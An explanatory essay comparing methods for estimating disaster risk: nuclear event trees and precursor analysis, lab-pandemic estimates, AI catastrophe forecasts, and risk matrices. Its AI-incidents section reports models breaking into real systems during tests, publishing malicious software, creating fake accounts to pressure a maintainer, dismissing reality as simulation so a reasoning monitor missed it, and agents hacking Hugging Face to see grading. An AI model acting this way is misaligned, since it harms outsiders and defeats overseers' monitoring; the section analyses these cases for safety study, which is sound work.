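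Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions) a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it would. An estimated 10 per cent chance of nuclear war is different, because no measurement made now can show whether a war will happen.

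The distinction is useful, but it does not justify ignoring a speculative risk. A 2 per cent chance of an impact justified pointing telescopes at the asteroid YR4, but not evacuating a continent seven years early, when a few more observations could settle the question. For AI, the distinction supports spending on research before imposing drastic restrictions, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. That advice depends on research producing an answer in time, and nobody knows when dangerous AI might arrive, whereas astronomers knew the date when YR4 might hit.

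Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk may be zero because organisations don't give important work to untested machines. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A system that behaved well only until it had enough power could pass such tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, which developers can detect partly with the help of AI. Events since then give some grounds for doubt. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website, which shows that testing does not catch everything before a system can affect outsiders. The breach did not show that the later safeguards, which would have to stop a catastrophe, would fail too.

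Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, other dangers become far more important than misalignment, including job losses, inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the erosion of trust. They also think safety research focuses too much on what models could do and too little on how criminals actually use them. The model cards support part of this complaint, since developers rarely mention malicious use in them.

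But most of the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor list also barely appear in incident records. Social, economic and environmental harm made up only 4 per cent of incidents in Rao and colleagues' comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor and the people who fear a catastrophe therefore both want more attention for harms that the records largely miss, but they disagree about what evidence to use instead. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the history of earlier technologies, such as the inequality and harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution. People who fear a catastrophe rely on arguments about how more capable systems would behave. The historical evidence comes from real events, but it is a good guide only if AI resembles electricity and the steam engine in the ways that matter.

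### Small harms that build up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh rejects the sharp division between present harms and catastrophe. She calls the usual picture, in which a superintelligent system suddenly destroys or disables humanity, the decisive hypothesis. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

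In this account, faked videos reduce trust in elections and the news, cyberattacks damage infrastructure, and automation disrupts the economy. None of these threatens civilisation alone, but the systems depend on each other, so damage to one makes damage to another harder to repair. For example, a government that nobody believes will struggle to calm a bank run. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived sets off failures that spread from one system to the next.

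The argument depends on how often disruptions occur and how quickly institutions repair the damage, as an invented example shows. Suppose disruptions do 5 units of damage to public institutions each year, and each year the institutions repair half the damage left over from the year before. The damage levels off at 10 units, so institutions that collapse at 16 units are safe indefinitely. If disruptions become twice as common, the damage reaches 10 units in the first year, 15 in the second and 17.5 in the third, and the institutions collapse even though no single disruption was worse than before. If they could repair three-quarters of the leftover damage each year, the total would never exceed about 13 units, and they would survive.

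In Kasirzadeh's account, minor harms help cause catastrophe, so their frequency can matter even if none of them resembles one. Small chemical leaks, by contrast, help predict large ones because both have the same causes. If she is right, work against deepfakes and fraud also reduces existential risk, and much of the dispute over whether existential risk distracts from present harms no longer applies.

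The outcome in the example depends entirely on the repair rate and the point of collapse, and nobody knows either figure for a real society. Kasirzadeh suggests that experts could set critical thresholds by studying past trends and monitoring new developments, but leaves the values to later work. Without those values the hypothesis is hard to test, because a society that hasn't collapsed could be close to its limit or far from it. Many harms also do little lasting damage. Trust in elections may take decades to recover, but a bank can refund a stolen payment within days.

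Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern about gradual damage but doubt that it would end in extinction or permanent collapse. They also think her account still depends heavily on attackers, such as hackers, while they worry about companies and governments pursuing their ordinary interests. They favour resilience, which would raise the repair rate in the example through a stronger free press, better defences against cyberattacks and early warning systems. These measures would be worth having under either hypothesis, though they would do less against a superintelligent system that acted suddenly. To find out whether damage is building up, researchers would need to spend many years tracking such things as trust in institutions and recovery times after attacks, because incident counts include harms but not repairs.

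## Estimates for disasters with little or no record

Engineers who have never seen a particular disaster can often count the failures that would have to come before it. A factory with no recorded explosions will still have records of gas leaks, failed alarms and jammed fans, and an engineer can combine these to estimate the chance of an explosion. Without those records, planners have to rely on people's judgment.

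### An event tree for a gas explosion

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Multiplying the chances along one path gives the frequency of its outcome. The table follows the worst path for an invented laboratory that uses a flammable gas.

| Step | Chance | How often events get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Gas leaks | once in 10 years | once in 10 years |
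| The alarm fails | 1 in 50 | once in 500 years |
| The extractor fan fails | 1 in 20 | once in 10,000 years |
| Something ignites the gas | 1 in 10 | once in 100,000 years |

No laboratory could learn the last figure from its own explosions, but maintenance logs could supply most of the others.

The multiplication assumes that the alarm and the fan fail independently. Suppose both run off one electrical circuit that is dead 1 per cent of the time, which accounts for half of the alarm's failures and a fifth of the fan's. Each still fails as often as before, but the chance that both are out together rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 96. The explosion would then happen about once every 9,600 years, ten times as often as under the original estimate.

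Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Testing the alarm one week and the fan the next would not reveal it, because each would pass as often as expected. Adding safeguards doesn't necessarily help either. A second fan on the same circuit, as reliable as the first, would cut the estimated frequency twentyfold but the true frequency by only about 4 per cent. A very low figure from a tree with many safeguards therefore depends mostly on the assumption that they fail independently. The tree also leaves out any path to an explosion that nobody thought of.

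### Precursor analysis at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses event trees to estimate how close real incidents came to disaster. American nuclear plants must report sufficiently serious equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns, and the NRC has analysed these reports since 1979. Its analysts enter each incident into a computer model of the plant. The model treats the equipment that failed in the incident as failed and gives the equipment that worked its usual chance of failing. It then calculates the probability that the incident would have led to damage to the reactor's core. The NRC classes an incident as a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

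The same method works for the invented laboratory, with the alarm and fan on separate circuits. Suppose gas leaked and the alarm stayed silent, but the fan cleared the room. An injury log would not include the leak. The fan had a 1 in 20 chance of failing, and the gas then had a 1 in 10 chance of igniting, so the leak had a 1 in 200 chance of causing an explosion. A hundred such laboratories would together have a leak like this about every five years, but an explosion only once in a thousand years, so the leaks would provide evidence about explosions long before one happened.

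One of the NRC's most serious cases occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, and only a thin inner lining was holding in the cooling water. The lining held, and nobody was hurt. The NRC later put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

Precursor analysis relies on event trees, so any flaws in them affect its estimates. If a plant's model leaves out a shared circuit, the analysis will underestimate the risk in every incident where that circuit matters.

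### How the first reactor estimates turned out

In 1975 a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen completed the *Reactor Safety Study* for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It was the first full event-tree analysis of nuclear power, and it estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but thought the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island.

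For a 1982 NRC study, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory added up the precursors that American plants had reported from 1969 to 1979. They estimated one case of severe core damage every 220 to 590 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times Rasmussen's rate.

Later experience lies between the two estimates. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so Rasmussen's rate implies one core melt. There have been three major accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), which melted the cores of five reactors. At that rate, the chance of three or more such accidents would be about 8 per cent. The Oak Ridge figure is too high, since it implies at least seven melts in the roughly 4,000 reactor-years that American plants have run since Three Mile Island, and there have been none. Operators changed their equipment and training after that accident, so part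 of the difference is probably a real improvement.

Neither comparison is exact. Rasmussen's team studied two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. Several smaller or experimental reactors have also melted some of their fuel, and counting them would increase the error in the 1975 rate. Still, an estimate too low by a factor of about three to five is a good result for an accident with almost no record. It is also close to the best anyone could hope for, since engineers had designed the whole system and had failure records for many of its parts.

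The accidents involved the kinds of failure that event trees handle badly. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling worked, but operators misread the effects of a stuck valve and cut it back. At Fukushima, one tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once.

### The dispute over a laboratory-made pandemic

Biologists have fewer failure records from which to calculate the probability of a disaster. In 2011 two research groups, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape and spread.

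In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They multiplied three factors:

- Infection. American high-containment laboratories had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year.
- Spread. Simulations of outbreaks suggested a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would start a worldwide epidemic.
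- Deaths. The toll depended on how deadly the virus was, and ran as high as 1.4 billion.

The first two factors give a yearly chance of a pandemic between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 1,000 for each laboratory doing such work. Lipsitch and Inglesby included the third factor to calculate an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier replied in 2015 that his laboratory's work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. He argued that the general infection record did not apply because none of the four infections involved a virus and his staff had protection that most laboratories lacked, including sealed cabinets, respirators, flu vaccination, antiviral drugs and isolation after an exposure. It was also unclear whether a virus adapted to ferrets would spread between people.

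Each of these points is a fair reason to go below 0.2 per cent. But getting from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 33 billion means dividing the probability by more than three million. That would take between six and seven safeguards that each stop nine accidents in ten and fail independently. The invented laboratory shows how much a single shared weakness can change such a calculation, and real laboratories have shared weaknesses too. In 2014 a flu laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a milder bird-flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. Nobody fell ill, but every precaution that depends on knowing what is in the tube would have failed together.

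The published record of accidents also suggests that human error is the main weakness. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) attributes 69 per cent of 309 infections to procedural errors such as poor technique or the wrong equipment. It also reports 16 escapes, including three of the SARS virus, three of poliovirus and one of H5N1. As with the Canadian reports, nobody can turn these counts into rates.

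Escapes are also evidence about the second factor. In 2004 workers at a laboratory in Beijing caught SARS, and the infection spread to one worker's mother, who died, and to others before officials contained it. SARS is easier to contain than flu because most patients pass it on only once they are visibly ill. The flu pandemic of 1977 may be a closer case. Its virus was nearly identical to strains from the 1950s, and many virologists suspect a laboratory or vaccine-trial accident. Such a case makes Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years hard to believe, even though the figure covers only his own laboratory and practices have improved since 1977.

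In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a more general objection to extremely small estimates, which is that the argument behind an estimate can itself be wrong. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that Fouchier's reasoning contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the true risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 1 in 10,000 a year. The overall risk is then about 1 in a million a year, some 33,000 times Fouchier's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Anyone defending a figure as low as his would have to be almost certain of every step in the reasoning.

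Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is the more useful of the two because it is based on recorded infections, although there were only four and they involved other kinds of microbe. When they instead used records from a single federal research institute, they got an infection rate of 1 per cent per full-time worker per year. A laboratory as well protected as Fouchier's is probably safer than their range implies, but there are no data on how much safer.

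### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Estimates for AI disasters mostly come from asking people directly. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions, spent months exchanging arguments about threats to humanity. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency gives his own estimate.

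| Who | Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power | 5–10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover, if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can | about 50% |

The first three rows are medians, and the researchers' figure depended on how the survey worded the question. The highest figure is about 130 times the lowest, but the figures are for different outcomes. A takeover need not kill everyone, and Christiano's 50 per cent applies only to a world that takes no serious precautions. He hopes people will do better, but thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. The 2026 survey by Saeri and colleagues set a much lower threshold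 for catastrophe, which helps explain why its participants gave many kinds of catastrophe at least a 10 per cent chance of happening within five years.

Differences in wording can't explain all of the disagreement. The tournament's specialists and superforecasters answered the same question after months of debate, and the specialists' median was still eight times the superforecasters'. Within the 2023 survey, 38 to 51 per cent of the researchers, depending on the question, gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance.

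There is little evidence that anyone is good at such forecasts. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's shorter-term questions. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across all the questions settled by then, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was unrelated to how much they worried about extinction. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress, which is a reason to distrust their predictions of when things will happen. It is weaker evidence that they misjudged the danger, because faster progress could also bring better defences.

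Small probabilities are hard to check even when the events are ordinary. If someone gives 100 separate events a 3 per cent chance each and none of them happens, the rule of three suggests that the estimate was too high. But if the true chance were 1 per cent, none of the events would happen 37 per cent of the time. Telling a 1 per cent chance from a 3 per cent chance reliably would take hundreds of forecasts, and there are not hundreds of independent AI catastrophes to forecast.

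*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a late 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, rejects these numbers altogether. P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The essay's two writers, who have spent their careers arguing against environmental predictions of doom, want people to examine how disasters could actually happen and what assumptions lie behind apparently precise figures. They also think extinction is the wrong standard. They criticise a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more.

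The argument for examining the path step by step is a good argument for using an event tree, which is a different kind of estimate. Some estimate is still needed, because a government that decides to spend nothing on preventing an AI takeover has acted as though the chance were negligible.

### Break-ins during AI tests as possible precursors

In 2026, AI developers and testers reported several cases in which models entered real computer systems during security tests. These cases are the closest AI equivalent of the NRC's precursors.

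*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covers four such cases. Anthropic had given its Claude models fictional break-in exercises and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In seven runs, the models gained access to outside organisations' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

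Anthropic identified two faults. One was recklessness, in that models tended to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, in which models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the case with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

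Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one security exercise. In the worst of these, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt did no real-world harm, so its potential severity was well above its realised severity.

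AISI's researchers then rebuilt the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the attack rate varies a great deal between models. When Anthropic replayed the July incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time and three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent of the time (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

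An NRC analyst would next ask how likely each incident was to grow into a disaster. After a model starts to act harmfully, monitoring would have to miss it, its actions would have to spread well beyond the original task, and people would have to fail to shut it down. Nobody has measured those chances. If each is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, and the three are independent, the incident had between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in a billion chance of becoming a catastrophe. The NRC would call an incident at the high end of that range a significant precursor and would not count one at the low end as a precursor.

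Sceptics have reason to favour the low end of the estimates. Breakthrough Journal points out that every high-profile incident came from tests meant to push models to their limits, and finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. Anthropic and AISI had switched off safeguards that Anthropic's public products have. None of Anthropic's four incidents involved several agents working together, an attempt to hide what had happened, or a goal beyond the assigned exercise.

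Precursor analysis, as standard, gives each missing safeguard its normal chance of working. Anthropic partly did this when it tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents, and a filter in one of its commercial products would have blocked two of the three. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated.

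That miss matters more than a random failure would because the same bad reasoning led the model to attack and the monitor to ignore it. The two failures would therefore tend to occur together, like those of the alarm and fan on one circuit. Multiplying the chance of an attack by the monitor's average failure rate would underestimate the chance of an attack that the monitor misses.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Christiano makes a precursor argument about this larger case. He thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, with two very large exceptions: the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition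 to take control. People disagree about whether those further steps are unlikely or are just the next ones, and the incident doesn't settle the question.

The frequency of such incidents is also uncertain, because it depends on what counts as exposure. AISI's rate was 1 run in 12. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and found six of the seven runs, a rate of 1 in 23,500. AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access and a hard task, while many of Anthropic's runs may have offered no opportunity for an attack. Neither rate would apply to ordinary use.

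### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies estimate the danger of their own models, though usually in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its case on misalignment in eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. The company concluded that the overall risk was low.

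The claims work like the branches of an event tree, but the reader can't multiply them without numbers. If "very unlikely" means 1 to 5 per cent, and "somewhat likely" leaves a 30 to 45 per cent chance that the safeguards fail, the combined probability is 0.3 to about 2.3 per cent, before allowing for whether the models are capable of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic might have meant something quite different by either phrase.

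METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because training or safeguards would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

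This kind of "low" is more worrying than the one engineers give a reactor, because a reactor with good safeguards stays fairly safe while it runs, but a model that is safe because it isn't capable enough gives little assurance about its more capable successor. METR (2026) had reached a related verdict in May, when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's February report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI that automates research was very low.

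Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, whereas a regulator's analysts don't need the plant's permission to publish. Anthropic did not use the veto and made no redactions.

### What would make an estimate for AI trustworthy

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, compares plant engineers, who usually have years of failure data and detailed models of how accidents develop, with AI companies, which have benchmarks. The writer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk that remains after its precautions.

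AI companies could fairly quickly adopt some of the reporting, testing and outside checks that reactors have. They could report every incident in which a model acts outside its permitted limits, along with the number of runs and the safeguards in place, so that analysts could calculate rates. They could test safeguards together as well as one at a time, to find shared weaknesses like the one in Anthropic's monitoring. Outsiders could check the results, as some have begun to do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents independently. Since companies carry out millions of runs, they could soon have good estimates of how often a given model breaks out of a test or harms an outsider.

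The later branches of the tree are much harder to estimate because a model, unlike a valve, may behave differently when its reasoning identifies a test. The MIRI essay warns that training models to pass safety tests can also teach them to hide bad behaviour that operators would otherwise have seen. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. That would help only with the failures testers see.

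Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour as serious as Mythos 5's. The company has since added tests based on the incidents. In one of these tests, two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world, partly because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the exercise was simulated.

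Reactor estimates also became trustworthy because experience could correct them. About 400 reactors run at once, so each year adds about 400 reactor-years of evidence. By the rule of three, it would take about 75 years without a core melt to show that the yearly chance per reactor is below 1 in 10,000. There is only one world to observe for a worldwide AI catastrophe, so showing that its yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 years without one, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout. Planners will have to keep using judgment for the last steps on the path to such a catastrophe, and they should give a wide range of probabilities for those steps instead of multiplying the probabilities together to get a reassuringly small number.

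## Methods that score and rank hazards

Planners who have estimated several dangers still have to decide which to tackle first. They can count incidents, or multiply frequency by average severity. When they lack the figures for that, they often score each hazard on short scales and combine the scores. These methods can rank the same hazards quite differently, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

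### Four rankings of one laboratory

The invented laboratory has three hazards: 100 cuts a year (1 unit of harm each), a serious burn every 5 years (200 units) and a fatal fire every 200 years (50,000 units). Cuts rank first by incident count, but fires have the highest expected loss, at 250 units a year compared with 100 for cuts and 40 for burns.

A risk matrix is a grid with frequency categories along one side and severity categories along the other. Each cell has a colour or number that sets the priority of the hazards in it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes the five likelihood bands in Britain's National Risk Register: below 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 25, and above 25. If a safety officer numbers these bands 1 to 5 and applies them to the yearly chance of each hazard, cuts get a 5, burns (about 18 per cent) a 4 and fires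 (0.5 per cent) a 2. On a severity scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (catastrophic), the officer might give cuts a 1, burns a 3 and fires a 5. Many organisations then multiply the two numbers.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers use in the aerospace and car industries, adds a third scale. A team lists the ways a process could fail and scores each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability. A high detectability score means people would probably not notice the failure before it did harm. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes hospital teams that gave an occurrence score of 9 to failures expected every three to four days, which is how often the laboratory's cuts happen. The other scores in the last row of the table are invented.

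| Method | Cuts | Burns | Fires | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per year | 100 | 0.2 | 0.005 | Cuts, burns, fires |
| Expected loss per year | 100 | 40 | 250 | Fires, cuts, burns |
| Risk matrix (frequency × severity) | 5 × 1 = 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 5 = 10 | Burns, fires, cuts |
| Risk priority number (severity × occurrence × detectability) | 2 × 9 × 3 = 54 | 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 | 10 × 1 × 8 = 80 | Fires, burns, cuts |

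All four rankings are different. Burns come first on the matrix, although they have the lowest expected loss, because the categories hide large differences. Cuts are 500 times as frequent as burns but only one category higher. The top band also has no upper limit, so a laboratory with one cut every three years would get the same frequency score of 5 as this one. Fires would score 10 at any frequency from once in 500 years to once in 100, though their expected loss would range from 100 to 500 units a year.

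The risk priority number ranks fires first here, but small changes in judgment can alter the order. If the team decided that people often overlook cracked glassware and raised the detectability score for cuts from 3 to 5, cuts would score 90 and move from last place to first.

### Cox's critique of risk matrices

In the best-known critique of these grids, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox calculated that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Two hazards in the same cell get the same rating, however much they differ. If one hazard is in a higher frequency category and the other in a higher severity category, the right order often depends on exact values that the categories leave out.

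Cox's more serious criticism is that a matrix can be worse than guessing when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones severe. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) restates his example, which uses only a two-by-two matrix. Suppose a company classes a yearly chance above 50 per cent as high, and a loss above £50,000 as high. A hazard that is high on both is rated high, one that is high on neither is rated low, and the rest are rated medium.

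| Hazard | Yearly chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | £10,000 | Medium | £6,500 |
| B | 40% | £35,000 | Low | £14,000 |
| C | 15% | £60,000 | Medium | £9,000 |

Hazard B has the lowest rating and the highest expected loss. All three hazards lie on a line where the chance, as a fraction, and the loss, in units of £100,000, add up to 0.75. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so expected loss is highest in the middle of the line, which falls in the low-rated cell. Every low-rated hazard on the line has an expected loss above £12,500 a year, and every medium-rated one has an expected loss below that. The matrix therefore always puts a low-rated and a medium-rated hazard on this line in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get the order right half the time.

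Few sets of hazards lie on such a line, but the general pattern is common. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that this is partly because organisations have already worked to make the most serious accidents rare. The three-hazard laboratory also fits the pattern. Its matrix correctly ranks fires above cuts but wrongly ranks burns above both, so only one of the three pairs is in the right order.

Cox also argued that nobody can objectively assign a severity category to a hazard with uncertain consequences. For example, most laboratory fires cause minor damage, but a few kill someone. Two safety officers considering the same fires might therefore rate them differently, one as a fairly frequent event of minor severity and the other as a rare catastrophe.

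Even a flawed risk matrix should separate the largest risks from the smallest. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, calls this requirement weak consistency. A matrix that meets it can't have a red cell sharing an edge with a green one, because hazards on either side of the edge could have almost the same expected loss. The Journal of Petroleum Technology describes a review that found inconsistent colours in most of the papers on risk matrices it examined, including some red cells that were less risky than yellow ones.

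### Why multiplying rank numbers is unsound

A severity scale is ordinal, which means its numbers rank harms without measuring how much worse one is than another. In the laboratory, a category 5 harm is 50,000 times as bad as a category 1 harm, not five times. Any other numbers in the same order would describe the categories equally well. If the officer numbered the severity categories 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, fires would score 20 and rank above burns, which score 12, even though the hazards themselves had not changed.

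Multiplying category numbers can misrank hazards even when each step up either scale multiplies frequency or severity by the same factor. Suppose that factor is five. A hazard in category 1 for frequency and category 5 for severity then has the same expected loss as a hazard in category 3 for both, but their matrix scores are 5 and 9. Category numbers on this kind of scale behave like logarithms, so people should add them, which gives both hazards a score of 6.

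Risk priority numbers have the same flaw with three scales. Shebl and colleagues summarise several odd results that the engineer John Bowles had pointed out:

- Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur. The highest is 1,000 and the next highest is 900.
- Teams can reach 60, 72 or 120 by 24 different combinations of scores each, which may describe very different dangers.
- Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity score by one point adds 64 in the first case and 24 in the second.

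Quality Digest (2020) gives a manufacturing example in which two failures have the same risk priority number, 240. One could kill a customer, but the factory would catch almost every case before shipping (10 × 8 × 3). The other could only slightly annoy a customer, but the factory would catch very few cases (3 × 8 × 10).

AIAG (2019), an American car industry group, announced a new handbook with its German counterpart, VDA, that replaces the risk priority number with tables of "action priority". The tables give the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Manufacturers already had to deal with any failure that scored 9 or 10 for severity, whatever its risk priority number.

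Looking up a priority in a table avoids the faulty multiplication, but someone still has to decide how much severity should count. Giving it too much weight would keep laboratory fires at the top of the list even if they happened once in 20,000 years, with an expected loss of only 2.5 units a year.

### How well matrices work in practice

Defenders of the risk matrix mostly value the discussion it prompts. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, considers matrices very effective for presenting data and getting quick results in a workshop, although inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In a reply to Cox, Talbot also objects that the only consequence table in Cox's paper is a poor example of how to define consequences. Better definitions would help two officers agree on what counts as a fire, but they would not prevent the reversal in the two-by-two example, where every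 chance and loss was given exactly.

Planners can assess hazards without a matrix even when they have little data. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* notes that people recommend matrices most strongly for such hazards, but an officer who puts fires in the 0.2 to 1 per cent band has already roughly estimated their frequency. Multiplying that by a rough estimate of the loss takes little extra work, and the officer can then see how far the result depends on each guess.

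Vatanpour and colleagues tested how often the reversals happen with real hazards. They placed 12 infections that Canadians could catch from blood transfusions on a matrix. The more severe infections were generally rarer (rank correlation −0.81), as Cox's argument requires. The matrix still separated medium risks from low ones correctly, though the risks it rated low differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers found reversals only after adding four invented infections based on a curve through the real data.

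This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers used their own judgments of each infection's severity both to place it on the matrix and to calculate its "true" risk. They advise organisations to keep using matrices to start a discussion, but not to base decisions on the result alone.

People often disagree about where a hazard belongs on a risk matrix. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that assessors gave vastly different ratings to the same hazards in public leisure and travel, even after long reflection. Ball and Watt traced the differences to the assessors' beliefs and worldviews. This weakens the claim that a shared matrix makes decisions consistent.

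Matrices can also be hard to read. Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments in which 2,699 British adults answered questions about pairs of imaginary flood risks. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix got 7.6 of 18 comparison questions right on average, not clearly different from the 7.2 for people who read a short paragraph instead. In the second, the researchers relabelled the scales from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, to show that each level was five times the one below. The average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4.

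The new labels helped both people who read text and people who saw a matrix, so the benefit came mainly from the numbers. Most professional planners know their hazards better than these participants did, but they may be just as likely to forget that a step from 4 to 5 is bigger than a step from 1 to 2.

Shebl and colleagues compared FMEA with a hospital's own records. Two teams in England had listed what could go wrong with the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers found 22 relevant incidents in three years of reports. Nine were of types the teams had not listed, and seven of those were missed doses. For the failures that appeared in both the lists and the reports, staff had reported no harm or minor harm, while the teams had mostly given severity scores of 5 to 7 out of 10.

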